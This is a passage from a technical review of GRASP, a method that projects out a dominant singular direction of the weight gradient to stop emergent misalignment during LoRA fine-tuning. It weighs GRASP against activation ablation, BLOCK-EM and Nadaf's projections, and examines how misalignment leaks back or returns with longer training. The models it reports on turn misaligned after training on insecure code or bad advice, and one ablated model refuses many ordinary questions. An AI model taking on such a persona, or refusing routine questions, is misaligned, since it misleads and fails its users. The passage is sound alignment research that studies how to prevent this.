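The second theorem bounds how much the projection removes from later gradients. A single direction can hold at most $\lVert M \rVert_F/\sqrt{r_T}$ of the average task gradient, so with 16 modes GRASP removes at most a quarter of that gradient's norm. In the worst case, $uv^\top$ coincides with one of the modes. Most of the task gradient still remains, but an example that concerns only the part of the task that mode represents could lose nearly all of its gradient.

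For the spurious part, the theorem puts the removed fraction close to 1. With an alignment of 0.9, the projection removes a component with 90% of the spurious gradient's norm but still leaves a perpendicular component with $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 44\%$ of it, because perpendicular components add in squares. The published proof treats this remainder as proportional to the alignment error, which doesn't follow from the first theorem. A more general theorem in the same paper fixes this by bounding the angles directly. With the same numbers, the sine of each angle is at most $0.05/0.95 \approx 0.053$, and the projection leaves about 7% of the spurious gradient.

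### What the measured spectra imply

If the assumptions hold, one singular value should stand out in each weight change. In the medical-advice model, averaged over 196 matrices, the largest singular value accounts for 60.2% of the update's variance and is 2.3 times the second. The gap is clearest in layer 14, where the largest is 7 times the second. In the political model, the corresponding averages are 63.4% and 2.8 times. The remaining singular values decline smoothly, each 1.1 to 1.4 times the next.

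These gaps are too small for the theorem to guarantee much. In the worked example, the spurious part is 20 times as strong as any single task direction, so the largest singular value would have to be at least 19 times the second. A ratio of only 2.3 means that the task and noise together reach at least 30% of the spurious strength in some direction. The theorem then guarantees an alignment of 0.39 at best, and even a ratio of 7 supports only 0.75. The true alignment may be much better, but the spectra don't establish that it is.

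A gap also doesn't show whether the dominant direction is the unwanted one. The natural control is a model fine-tuned on good medical advice. If its largest singular value also accounted for about 60% of the variance, the gap would be an ordinary consequence of LoRA training.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the top direction in the insecure-code model can't have encoded the task, because blocking it removed the misalignment and preserved most of the task performance. This is suggestive, but the second run could have learned the task through other directions. Blocking the second-largest pair instead, or a random one, would show whether the choice of direction mattered.

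The method extends to features with more than one dimension. The developer finds the largest drop between neighbouring singular values on a logarithmic scale and projects out all the directions whose singular values are above it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise trusting a drop only if it recurs across many matrices, data splits or checkpoints. They say the theorem shouldn't be applied without such a drop.

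### When the largest update is the task

An ordinary task can produce a single dominant direction without any spurious feature. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) derives the first LoRA gradient for a classification task. For two classes, and leaving aside LoRA's own projection, its formula reduces to

$$\pi_1\pi_2\,(g_1 - g_2)(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^\top,$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of the two classes, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their average activations, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the average gradients at the matrix's output. This matrix has rank one, and the direction it reads is the difference between the classes, which is exactly what the task requires. *LoRA-One* (2025) finds something similar in a linear model, where the first full gradient has the same rank as the weight change that the task calls for.

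The two-feature example, in which $x_1$ carries the task label $y$ and $x_2$ the spurious feature $s$, shows how badly GRASP can fail in this case. A classifier with one output has a single row of weights, so every update to it has rank one. The naive least-squares fit puts weights of 0.58 on $x_1$ and 0.30 on $x_2$, and GRASP would block that combination in the second run. The best remaining weights are −0.30 on $x_1$ and 0.59 on $x_2$, so the new classifier relies on the spurious feature and gives the task feature a weight with the wrong sign. It is correct 80.8% of the time where $y = s$, but only 0.4% where $y \neq s$.

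This example violates both the task complexity and surprise assumptions, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider it an advantage that the bound becomes vacuous when the assumptions fail, but the algorithm still finds and blocks a top pair of singular vectors for every matrix. They suggest that developers inspect these vectors and use domain knowledge to judge whether the direction is spurious, which requires some of the human judgement that an unsupervised method was supposed to avoid.

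Surprise is also a poor test of whether a feature is unwanted. In the data with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, both features are unusual for the model, and GRASP would block the stronger one, or a mixture of the two, regardless of which one the developer wanted to keep. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the top singular vectors of a weight change to monitor what a model has learned, on the view that they encode the key capabilities fine-tuning introduced, which can be the ones the developer intended.

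Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, report the opposite ordering. They fine-tuned all the weights of three chat models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four classification tasks that contain natural shortcuts, such as word overlap between two sentences. They then kept only the largest 5 to 20% of the singular directions in each weight change. The accuracy gap between majority and minority groups shrank by 23 to 68%, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. When they kept only the smallest directions instead, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap closed. In these models, the task seems to depend on the largest directions and the shortcut on the smaller ones, so removing the top direction would be a mistake.

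Both findings may be right, because the shortcuts differ. Word overlap predicts the label in only some of the examples, and Sun and Troitskii suggest that weak, inconsistent regularities end up in the tail. A persona that affects every example would add up to a much larger change in the weights. The training methods differ too. No LoRA model trained at ranks from 16 to 256 had both a small gap and full accuracy, and Sun and Troitskii infer that LoRA mixes task and shortcut in one subspace. They varied the training rank but did not truncate finished LoRA updates, so the comparison doesn't show where LoRA puts either signal. They also acknowledge that some of the improvement on natural datasets could come from a partial return to the base model.

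Their spectra are another reason not to identify a feature by its singular value. Within each model, the spectra looked nearly the same for all datasets, including a film-review dataset in which a planted marker perfectly predicted the label and was, by their account, all that fine-tuning had to learn. A developer couldn't have told from the singular values alone whether the top singular directions of the update encoded the task or the shortcut.

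### Whether the projection holds during training

Both theorems treat the weight change as a plain sum of gradients, but LoRA doesn't add gradients up that way. It trains the factors $A$ and $B$, and since $B$ starts at zero, the first step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G A^\top A.$$

*LoRA-GA²* (2026) describes LoRA as passing every gradient through the adapter's subspace. Every input direction in the update, including $v$, must be a combination of the rows of $A$. If $A$ starts with 32 random rows in a space of 5,120 dimensions, the best such combination has a cosine of about 0.08 with a given $v_S$, so the naive run can recover $v_S$ only if training turns $A$ towards it. *LoRA-One* proves that LoRA aligns with the first full gradient in a linear model, which makes such a turn plausible in a language model but doesn't prove that it happens. The starting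 $A$ can also distort the update's spectrum because, according to *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026), plain gradient descent reweights the gradient by the squared singular values of $A$.

The blocked direction returns to the weight updates in the second run for the same reason. The projected gradient $G'$ has no component along $uv^\top$, but $G'A^\top A$ generally does, because multiplying by $A^\top A$ mixes the input directions.

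AdamW, the optimiser used in these experiments, causes another leak because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose a matrix has one output and three inputs, and $v$ is proportional to $(1, 1, 1)$. The gradient $(2, -1, -1)$ sums to zero, so it has no component along $v$. Adam's first step keeps only the signs and moves the weights in proportion to $(1, -1, -1)$, which sums to −1. A third of the step's length lies along $v$, the direction that the projection had removed from the gradient. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the leakage to running averages left over from before the projection began, but in this example it appears at the first step.

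They measured the leakage in the medical-advice model. For each of the 196 matrices, they computed the alignment between the final weight change and the blocked direction,

$$\rho = \frac{|u^\top \Delta W\, v|}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F}.$$

| | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tune | 0.718 | 0.713 | 0.976 |
| GRASP | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.061 |

The mean fell by a factor of 49, and every matrix improved by at least a factor of 18. The blocked direction is nearly absent from the finished update, although the paper overstates the typical result when it calls the leakage several orders of magnitude smaller than the original component.

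It is less certain how much of this drop the projection caused. The naive figure is high by construction, because $u$ and $v$ are that model's own top pair. A second naive fine-tune that started from a different random $A$ might also align poorly with the first run's $v$. If its alignment were as low as 0.015, the check would provide no evidence about the projection's effect. Comparing GRASP with such a run would show how much of the drop came from the projection.

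### Directions taken from activations instead

The weight-gradient projection that Nadaf found almost ineffective took its directions from activations. He combined the persona directions from the three layers where he had tried ablation into a subspace of at most 12 dimensions with orthonormal basis $U$. He trained adapters only on the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and replaced the gradient of $B$ at every step with

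$$(I - UU^\top)\,\nabla B.$$

This stricter kind of projection stops the updates from writing anything new along the subspace, whatever the input. It had little effect on the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it, or on adherence to the risky-advice task, which was 81.9% with it and 80.1% without. When Nadaf instead allowed updates only within the subspace, misalignment fell to 11.5% and adherence to 50.7%.

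Fine-tuning evidently didn't need to write along the persona directions to bring out the persona. Later layers' pretrained weights already produce the persona in some contexts, so fine-tuning could write something else that those layers converted into it. Nadaf also found that the persona component made up only 0.3% of the finished weight updates in three published misaligned models, and that subtracting it didn't make the models less misaligned.

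If anything, this result supports taking directions from the weight change itself, as GRASP does. But a related test in the same study gave only modest results. Nadaf built an eight-dimensional subspace from the finished updates of the three published models and stopped a new fine-tune from writing into it. This lowered the log-probability margin of misaligned over aligned answers by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace of the same size. The share of answers judged misaligned fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, while GRASP removed most or all of the misalignment in its own tests. Nadaf used one subspace for all the matrices, whereas GRASP gives each matrix its own pair, and the models and data also differ.

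The constraint had a side effect that matters for the claim that GRASP spares pretrained content. Nadaf measured, as a margin, how readily the model could portray a competent bad character when asked. The margin was 9.31 after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.56 with the random subspace blocked, but 3.50 with the constraint. The pretrained weights didn't change. If the model also scored around 3.50 before fine-tuning, the constraint only stopped fine-tuning from strengthening the ability. If it scored much higher, leaving the pretrained weights in place didn't preserve the ability, because the rest of the update interfered with it.

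## How much of the fine-tuned task survives

Keeping an unwanted feature out of a model is useful only if the model still learns its task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared GRASP with activation ablation on three fine-tuning datasets. GRASP did well on insecure code, but its results were mixed on medical advice and hard to interpret on financial advice. Nadaf also projected directions out of the weight gradient, and in his experiment the model learned the task but still became misaligned.

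### Insecure code

Task retention is the share of the naive fine-tune's gain over the base model that remains after an intervention. If $T$ is a model's score on the task, then

$$R = \frac{T_{\text{method}} - T_{\text{base}}}{T_{\text{naive}} - T_{\text{base}}}.$$

For insecure code, $T$ is the percentage of 1,000 held-out prompts to which the 32-billion-parameter coding model replies with vulnerable code. $T$ is 39.9% before fine-tuning and 93.9% after naive fine-tuning, a gain of 54 points. With GRASP, it is 92.3% after three epochs (passes through the training data), so task retention is 97%. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report 98% because they divide 92.3 by 93.9 without subtracting the base score. The two figures are close here, but their method would give 42% to a model that had learned nothing.

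| Method | Epochs | Vulnerable code | Task retention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | none | 39.9% | 0% | not reported |
| Naive fine-tune | about 2 | 93.9% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Ablation, principal components | not reported | 84.8% | 83% | 0.5% |
| Ablation, autoencoder latents | not reported | 87.3% | 88% | 2.4% |
| Labelled probe | 1 | 78.8% | 72% | 0.6% |
| Labelled probe | 2 | 93.6% | 99% | 3.3% |
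| GRASP | 2 | 86.2% | 86% | 0.0% |
| GRASP | 3 | 92.3% | 97% | 0.0% |

The two ablation rows are versions of CAFT, which ablates concept directions throughout training. The labelled probe projects the weight gradient, as GRASP does, but takes its direction from activations. A judge model sorts the naive model's answers into misaligned and aligned groups, and the direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

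GRASP leads both ablation variants only at three epochs. At two epochs, its retention is between theirs, and its raw score differs from theirs by 1.1 and 1.4 points, which is within sampling error for 1,000 prompts. The five-point lead at three epochs is too large to be explained by sampling error alone, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

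It is unclear whether the methods had equal training. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the naive run as 750 steps, or about two epochs of the 6,000 examples, which implies 16 examples per step. But the settings they list, batches of four accumulated eight times, imply 32 examples per step and four epochs. If the naive run lasted two epochs, the fair figure for GRASP is 86%, and GRASP needed 50% more training than the naive model to reach 97%. If the naive run lasted four epochs, GRASP reached 97% with less training than the naive model, not counting the naive run that supplies GRASP's directions.

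The ablated models' training time isn't reported. Their scores are cited to Casademunt and colleagues and lack one of the two misalignment measures, so they probably come from that earlier publication. If so, the test prompts and the judge may differ too. A fair comparison would train all the methods on the same data for one, two and three epochs and plot retention against misalignment for each.

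The comparison should also include the naive fine-tune at each length, because less training can itself reduce misalignment. Some of the gap between the labelled probe's 0.6% after one epoch and the 4.0% baseline may come from the shorter training. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend a lower learning rate for models that developers can fine-tune only through a company's interface. In their test, this removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A method that needs two full training runs should do better than a lower learning rate does.

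The evidence that GRASP reduced misalignment is stronger than the evidence on how much of the task it retained. None of the GRASP model's 800 answers, 100 to each of eight general questions, counted as misaligned. This doesn't clearly separate it from the better ablation variant, whose 0.5% rate amounts to only four answers in 800. But Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report a measure that includes incoherent answers and code. On that measure, the naive model's rate was 59.1% and GRASP's was again 0.0%.

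The gap between 4.0% and 59.1% also makes it unclear what GRASP removed. Over 90% of the naive model's low-scoring answers must have been incoherent or code, so the strongest direction in the weight change may encode a habit of answering every question with code more than it encodes malice. Suppressing that habit would still be useful, but it would not be the same as removing a malicious persona. Counting how many of the 800 answers contain code, for each model, would help to distinguish the two.

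### Bad medical advice

In the medical experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model for one epoch with each method. They measured misalignment on the same general questions. To measure task performance, they scored how closely the model followed the bad-advice style, from 0 to 5, on three answers to each of 50 held-out medical prompts.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Refusals, out of 800 | Adherence |
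|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tune | 2.7% | at most 12 | 2.28 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3% | at most 12 | 2.85 |
| Ablation at inference only | 0.3% | 65 | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 10 | 2.28 |

Training-time ablation preserved the fine-tuned task best, ahead of both GRASP and the naive fine-tune. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' argument implies the opposite. They say ablation scored higher because it reduced the broad misalignment without disturbing the model's style on medical questions. That may be true, but it would mean that ablation can be selective.

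GRASP left fewer misaligned answers, but the counts are small. If nearly all 800 answers passed the filters, the rates correspond to about 22 misaligned answers for the naive model, 10 for training-time ablation and 4 for GRASP. If the answers are independent, a drop from 22 to 4 is very unlikely to be chance, but two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because the answers come from only eight questions and so aren't fully independent. GRASP may be better than training-time ablation on misalignment, but it appears to be worse on the task, so the data don't support the claim that it beats every baseline on the trade-off between the two.

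Inference-time ablation has the lowest misalignment rate, with two misaligned answers out of the 716 that remained after filtering, but the model often avoided answering. It refused 65 of the general questions and engaged with only 33% of the medical ones. The adherence score of 1.18 is an average over only the engaged answers, of which there were about 50. A developer who counted the rest as failures would rate this method even lower.

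The methods compared also differ in how much of the model they cover. For the ablation baselines, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took one direction per layer from the naive weight change and removed it in the 10 of 28 layers where it best separated examples in a reference set. GRASP constrained all 196 matrices that had adapters. Ablating more layers might have lowered misalignment further or damaged task performance. The researchers also don't report whether the training-time projection stayed on during testing. If they switched it off, the model had its pretrained activations back when it answered the medical questions, so the result can't show how much permanent deletion would harm task performance.

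Task retention cannot be calculated without an adherence score for the untouched model. If that score were 0.5, retention would be 100% for GRASP and 132% for training-time ablation. If it were 2.0, ablation's retention would be 304%. GRASP's would still be 100%, but only because its score equals that of naive fine-tuning.

### Right-leaning financial advice

For the third experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues built a dataset from human-written Reddit posts. They filtered 250,000 documents from 43 finance forums down to 16,358 and had GPT-4o classify the political lean of each. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 2,385 right-leaning documents and 1,022 neutral ones. They had it write 600 continuations on topics such as healthcare, immigration and gun control, and scored the political lean of each from 0 (left) to 1 (right). GPT-4o also rated the financial substance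 of 150 answers to personal finance questions from 0 to 5, ignoring tone and politics.

| Method | Political score | Drift from the untouched model | Financial content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.336 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Naive fine-tune | 0.473 | 0.137 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 0.459 | 0.123 | 0.87 |
| Ablation at inference only | 0.416 | 0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.061 | 0.99 |

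GRASP more than halved the drift relative to the naive model, a larger difference than sampling error would explain. Its 0.019 advantage over inference-time ablation is within sampling error. One published example suggests what kind of drift remains. Both models were prompted to continue a sentence about the proper role of government. The naive model's output accused legislators of trying to impose socialism. The GRASP model's output made no such accusation but still discussed protecting people's livelihoods from predation by the state.

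The model's financial content score fell from 1.69 before fine-tuning to 0.77 after naive fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP. By this measure, naive fine-tuning destroyed more than half of the model's financial content, and GRASP prevented about a quarter of that loss. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call the rise from 0.77 to 0.99 striking and say that it directly supports their case for preserving pretrained content. Task retention makes no sense here because naive fine-tuning produced no gain to retain. The formula would give GRASP 76%, which is the share of the loss that remains.

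A weaker fine-tune would produce the same pattern. If a developer halved the naive weight change, both the political score and the financial content would probably move back towards the untouched model. GRASP may have had a similar effect, because the directions it blocked held 63.4% of the variance of the naive weight change. If the second run learned the remaining directions as before, its weight change would be about 60% as large. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues don't report its size. To test whether GRASP did anything beyond weakening the fine-tune, one could scale the naive weight change down until it produced the same drift as GRASP, then compare the financial content.

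The training run was also very short. With 32 examples per step, 3,407 documents give about 106 steps, and the learning rate rose over the first 100. If those settings are right, the model trained at the full rate for only about six steps. All the methods shared this schedule, so it doesn't favour GRASP, but the results may reflect only an early stage of learning.

This dataset may not teach financial substance. Reddit posts are often short and casual, so a model that imitates them well may give less substantial answers. Loss on held-out neutral posts would measure the task more directly. If GRASP lowered that loss as much as naive fine-tuning did and still halved the drift, it would have separated the subject matter from the slant.

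### Nadaf's projection had no effect

Nadaf's experiment is the main evidence against gradient projection working in general. Removing persona directions from the weight gradient left the misalignment rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection, and the model learned to give risky financial advice about equally well with or without it. Each rate comes from 1,400 answers across two training runs, so an effect as large as GRASP's would have been obvious.

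The model kept the fine-tuned task, but it also stayed misaligned, so this result doesn't show whether the intervention was selective. When Nadaf removed the same kind of directions from the activations instead, the model lost both the task and the misalignment. None of his interventions greatly reduced misalignment while keeping the trained behaviour, but GRASP appears to do so on insecure code.

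The result is probably not due to Nadaf's Adam-family optimiser letting the blocked directions leak back into the update. He logged how much of the update fell inside the persona subspace but doesn't report the figure for this experiment. In a later experiment with the same projection and a different subspace, however, the blocked subspace held 17.1% of the unconstrained update and 0.08% of the constrained one.

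Nadaf took his directions from activations at three layers of the model before fine-tuning, so they describe how activations represent a reckless writer. He blocked the same subspace in every matrix. GRASP instead starts with a naive fine-tune on the same dataset that the second run will use, and takes a separate pair of directions for each matrix that describes what fine-tuning changed most.

Changing only the matrices that write to the residual stream is evidently enough to cause misalignment. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues put adapters on seven matrices in each layer, including those that read from the residual stream. Nadaf trained only the two that write to it, so his projection couldn't block changes in how the model reads its activations, but there were none to block. His model still became about as misaligned as one with adapters on all seven, at 26.7% compared with 27.7%.

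### Why one projection worked and the other didn't

The most likely explanation is that Nadaf blocked directions that fine-tuning hardly used. The persona component accounts for 0.3% of the published models' updates, barely more than the 0.23% expected for a random 12-dimensional subspace. In a later experiment, he took directions from those models' weight updates. A new fine-tune used these directions much more, and blocking them had a small effect. GRASP is designed to block the largest component.

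| Blocked directions | Share of the unconstrained update | Misaligned answers without and with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Persona directions from activations, Nadaf | about 0.3% | 26.7%, 26.6% |
| Directions from three misaligned models' weight updates, Nadaf | 17.1% | 22.6%, 20.9% |
| Strongest pair in each matrix, GRASP on medical advice | 60.2% | 2.7%, 0.5% |

Projections that block more of the update have larger effects. The shares blocked aren't strictly comparable, because the 0.3% comes from other models' updates and the 17.1% refers to only one of the two LoRA factors. But the gaps between the shares are so large that these differences are unlikely to explain the order.

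GRASP's labelled-probe baseline partly fits this explanation. Like Nadaf's method, it takes a direction from activations and removes it from the weight gradient. After two epochs, it left 3.3% of answers misaligned, close to the naive model's 4.0%. But on the unfiltered measure, it lowered the rate from 59.1% to 9.8%. Its direction came from the answers of an already misaligned model, which may have made that direction more relevant to the weight change than Nadaf's. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues don't explain how they turned one activation vector into the pair of input and output directions that GRASP's projection needs.

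*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* provides independent evidence that misaligned models' weights have something in common. It reports that the weight updates from different harmful datasets have relatively high cosine similarities and share low-dimensional subspaces. Because the datasets cover different subjects, this overlap is more likely to come from the misalignment than the task. But ordinary fine-tuning can also concentrate on a few directions. *Spectral Surgery* (2026) finds that the strongest output direction is similar across layers in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. A dominant direction that recurs throughout the network therefore needn't encode a persona.

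Blocking a large share of the update might also help regardless of what it encodes. In a 2026 LessWrong post about work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, Jason reports that optimisers which concentrate a LoRA update in fewer directions damage alignment more. A penalty that spread the update over more directions reduced the damage. GRASP may have a similar effect, since it removes the largest direction and forces the second run to use others. If so, GRASP works for a reason unrelated to identifying the spurious feature, and such a penalty could achieve the same result without a first training run.

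Differences in models and data could also explain some of the conflict. GRASP's naive models gave 4.0% and 2.7% misaligned answers by the filtered measure, while Nadaf's gave 26.7%, and a weaker tendency may be easier to suppress. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were much more prone to emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67, but Jason reports that size and model family barely matter.

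Running GRASP on Nadaf's model, with his financial data and his judge, would settle most of this. The experiment should compare four projections: the strongest pair from the naive update, the strongest pair from a fine-tune on good financial advice, Nadaf's persona directions, and arbitrary directions that hold as much of the naive update as the strongest pair does. If only the first removed the misalignment, the content of that pair would matter. If the arbitrary directions worked just as well, how much of the update was blocked would better explain the result.

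### Whether there was any pretrained content to save

The argument for using GRASP instead of ablation is that the pretrained model may use the blocked direction for the task. None of the three experiments tests whether it does. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write vulnerable code and give bad medical advice, so a high score shows that the second run learned these behaviours. The model could have learned them through other directions, without using anything pretraining had stored along the blocked one.

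The financial content score comes closest to testing whether the ablated direction carried useful information from pretraining, because it measures an ability that the untouched model had and fine-tuning damaged. Removing the direction from the naive model at inference raised the score slightly, from 0.77 to 0.82. If the ability depended on that direction, the score should have fallen further. On medical questions, inference-time ablation did serious damage, but it may have removed only what fine-tuning had added. Applying the same ablation to the untouched model would test this. If that model also began to avoid medical questions, the direction carried something from pretraining that the model needed.

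GRASP permits an even more specific test. For each matrix, the only pretrained quantity that the projection holds fixed is the number $u^\top W_0 v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the blocked output and input directions. A developer can set that number to zero in the untouched model and leave everything else alone:

$$W_0' = W_0 - (u^\top W_0 v)\, u v^\top.$$

If the edited model performs as well as the original on every relevant test, there was no useful pretrained content along that pair for GRASP to protect. This check requires no training, only the directions saved from the naive run. Even before any test, the size of $u^\top W_0 v$ can be compared with its typical value for a random pair of directions, which is about $\lVert W_0 \rVert_F / 5120$ in a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix. A value near that would suggest that the pretrained matrix does not map $v$ to $u$ especially strongly.

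The next step would be to run GRASP twice with the same directions and number of epochs, starting once from $W_0$ and once from $W_0'$. One run would hold the number at its pretrained value and the other at zero. Any difference in task performance would come from the pretrained content. The published comparison with ablation can't isolate that effect, because the methods also differ in which layers they change and in whether they act on weights or activations.

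The tests would have to include tasks that plausibly need the concept. For a malicious persona, these could be writing a villain's dialogue, recognising a fraudulent email and finding a vulnerability in someone else's program. Nadaf's test of whether a model can portray a capable bad character already covers villain dialogue and explanations of malware, in 120 prompts, but it would need a score for the untouched model, which his study lacks. The experiment also needs a case where removal should reduce performance, to show that it can detect a loss. Word overlap between sentences is a good candidate, since Joshi and colleagues found that erasing it lowered accuracy at judging whether one sentence implies another. If zeroing the pretrained content made no difference even in that case, the pairs of directions that GRASP blocks would probably be too narrow to hold the information it is meant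 to protect.

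## Whether the removed feature comes back with more training

Most of the fine-tuning results so far come from runs of one to three epochs. Blocking a feature changes the model or the optimiser's updates but not the training data, so using the feature may still reduce the loss. More training then gives the optimiser more steps in which to get around the block.

### How a blocked feature can return

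If a developer blocks several directions at one layer, earlier layers may learn to carry the feature to that layer along other directions. If the misbehaviour returns this way, a new search would find directions outside the blocked set, and replacing the layer's activations with those of the pretrained model would stop the misbehaviour.

Later layers may instead learn to produce the misbehaviour from activations that are harmless at the blocked layer. In that case, replacing the activations wouldn't help, but freezing the later layers during training would keep the misbehaviour from returning.

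The feature can also return along the same directions the developer removed it from. The optimiser may still make small updates along them, or parts of the network that the intervention missed may still produce activations along them. Measuring the activations or the weight change along those directions would reveal this.

Fine-tuning may also change what sparse autoencoder latents respond to, so a penalty on those latents could stay low even though they no longer represent the feature.

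### BLOCK-EM over several epochs

BLOCK-EM, the penalty that stops 20 latents at layer 20 from moving past their pretrained level, greatly reduced misalignment over a single epoch. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer on bad financial advice, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. They closely examined one relapsed model, trained for two epochs with $\lambda = 3{,}000$. About 32% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, compared with 40% after one epoch with no penalty. This penalty was less than a quarter as strong as the one used for their main results, so a relapse under a stronger penalty might work differently.

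The penalty stayed near zero throughout training, so the blocked latents did not rise again. The autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's activations well, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu take as a sign that the latents kept their meaning. This is weak evidence, since good reconstruction shows only that the latents together still describe the activations. Steering the relapsed model with the original 20 latents would test more directly whether each one still has its old effect.

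Two experiments make later layers an unlikely cause of the relapse. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 during training, misalignment still returned, so those layers didn't need to change. They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while it runs. At every token the relapsed model generated, they replaced its layer-20 activation with the pretrained model's activation for the same text. The layers above kept their relapsed weights, but misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The changes in later layers were therefore not enough to cause misalignment without a signal from layer 20 or below.

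A second patching experiment replaced only the activations for the prompt and varied the layer. Patching before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching at layer 20 or later. This also points to the earlier layers, though Ustaomeroglu and Qu call the evidence weak.

Patching locates the cause, but it isn't a remedy because it replaces the whole activation. This discards everything that fine-tuning changed in the first 20 layers, probably including much of the financial task. Scoring the patched model's financial advice would show how far the cause can be separated from the financial task at that layer.

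Ustaomeroglu and Qu also repeated their search for influential latents, comparing the relapsed model with the pretrained one. They scored each latent by how many percentage points of misalignment it could add to the pretrained model and remove from the misaligned one. The top 20 latents from the new search averaged 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. Layer 20 thus still had latents that could add or remove misalignment, but their effects were weaker. The drop may be partly because the relapsed model had less misalignment to remove.

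Penalising more latents was the only change Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried that clearly helped. A set of 100 latents, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment lower than the original 20 at every epoch and penalty strength shown. The number of latents may matter more than their source, because single-epoch comparisons showed little difference between sources when the sets were the same size. A control that added 80 more latents from the original search would settle this. However, larger sets tended to reduce task performance, and a strong penalty on a large set could destabilise training. Moving the penalty to the final layer worked less well, both over one epoch and over several.

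Results for other interventions are mixed. Nadaf ablated a whole persona subspace from the activations at three layers, and reports that the persona did not return in a second epoch of training. But the ablated model had also stopped giving the risky advice it was trained on, so it's hard to know whether training was still pushing it towards the persona. He also cites a study by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which penalising a trait's direction failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

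Steering a model away from a feature during training can make the feature stronger. Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during training, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to the optimiser compensating for the steering, which had made the persona component negative. They trained only one model per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

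### The labelled probe's second epoch

In the insecure-code experiment by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, gradient projection used a direction from the labelled probe. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one epoch to 3.3% after two. On the measure that includes incoherent answers and code, it rose from 1.0% to 9.8%. With GRASP, both measures were 0.0% after two and three epochs.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the model finding new directions in which to encode the persona. That is plausible, given what happened with BLOCK-EM, but the misalignment rates alone can't establish it. The optimiser may have leaked updates back into the blocked direction. The published leakage check doesn't rule this out, because it covers GRASP on medical advice and not the labelled probe. The rate after one epoch may also have been low because that model had learned much less of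 the task.

GRASP's result is more informative because its model learned the task. After three epochs, it wrote vulnerable code almost as often as the labelled-probe model did after two, so too little training can't explain the difference between 0.0% and 9.8%.

Three epochs are still too few to show that the block will last. A small calculation shows how slowly a feature can return. Suppose that the strength of an unwanted behaviour is

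$$b = w_1 + 0.1\,w_2,$$

where $w_1$ is a strong route to the behaviour and $w_2$ a weak one. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)^2$, so training rewards the behaviour until $b = 1$. With small gradient steps and both routes open, $b$ approaches 1 at a rate of $1 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$. If the developer blocks $w_1$, the rate is only 0.01:

$$b(t) = 1 - e^{-0.01t}.$$

Suppose the unblocked behaviour takes exactly one epoch to reach 95% of its full strength. The blocked behaviour then reaches 2.9% after one epoch, 8.5% after three and 26% after ten, and would take 101 epochs to reach 95%. A test that counts only openly harmful answers might detect nothing at three epochs, even though the behaviour is certain to return.

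In this example, the behaviour is certain to return because it is the only way to lower the loss. If a model can fit the training data without the persona, the pressure to restore it fades as the model learns the task, and the persona may never come back. This could be true of GRASP, but its task score was still rising between the second and third epochs, so training hadn't run long enough to tell.

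The number of test answers also limits the conclusion. Finding no misaligned answers among 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and possibly higher, because the answers came from only eight questions and may not be independent. A convincing durability test would train GRASP and a naive model until held-out loss stopped falling for both, test them after every epoch, and repeat this with several random seeds. If misalignment returned, decomposing GRASP's weight change again would show which directions had replaced the blocked ones.

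### Editing the weights after training

A developer who discovers the problem late may prefer to edit the finished model. Nadaf tried three such edits using persona directions he had extracted from activations, and none removed the disposition. He measured the outcome only by a log-probability margin, not by judging the edited models' written answers.

In one edit, he tried to separate the model's standing tendency to misbehave from its ability to portray a bad author on request. He took the directions for misbehaviour, set aside those shared with the ability, and deleted the rest. If the tendency were separable, it should have fallen much more than the ability. Instead, the ability fell slightly more, although the difference was within statistical error and the test could have missed a moderate effect.

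Another edit subtracted the tiny persona component from the weight changes of three published models. Where this had any measurable effect, it reduced the narrow behaviour the models had been trained on more than it reduced their broad misalignment.

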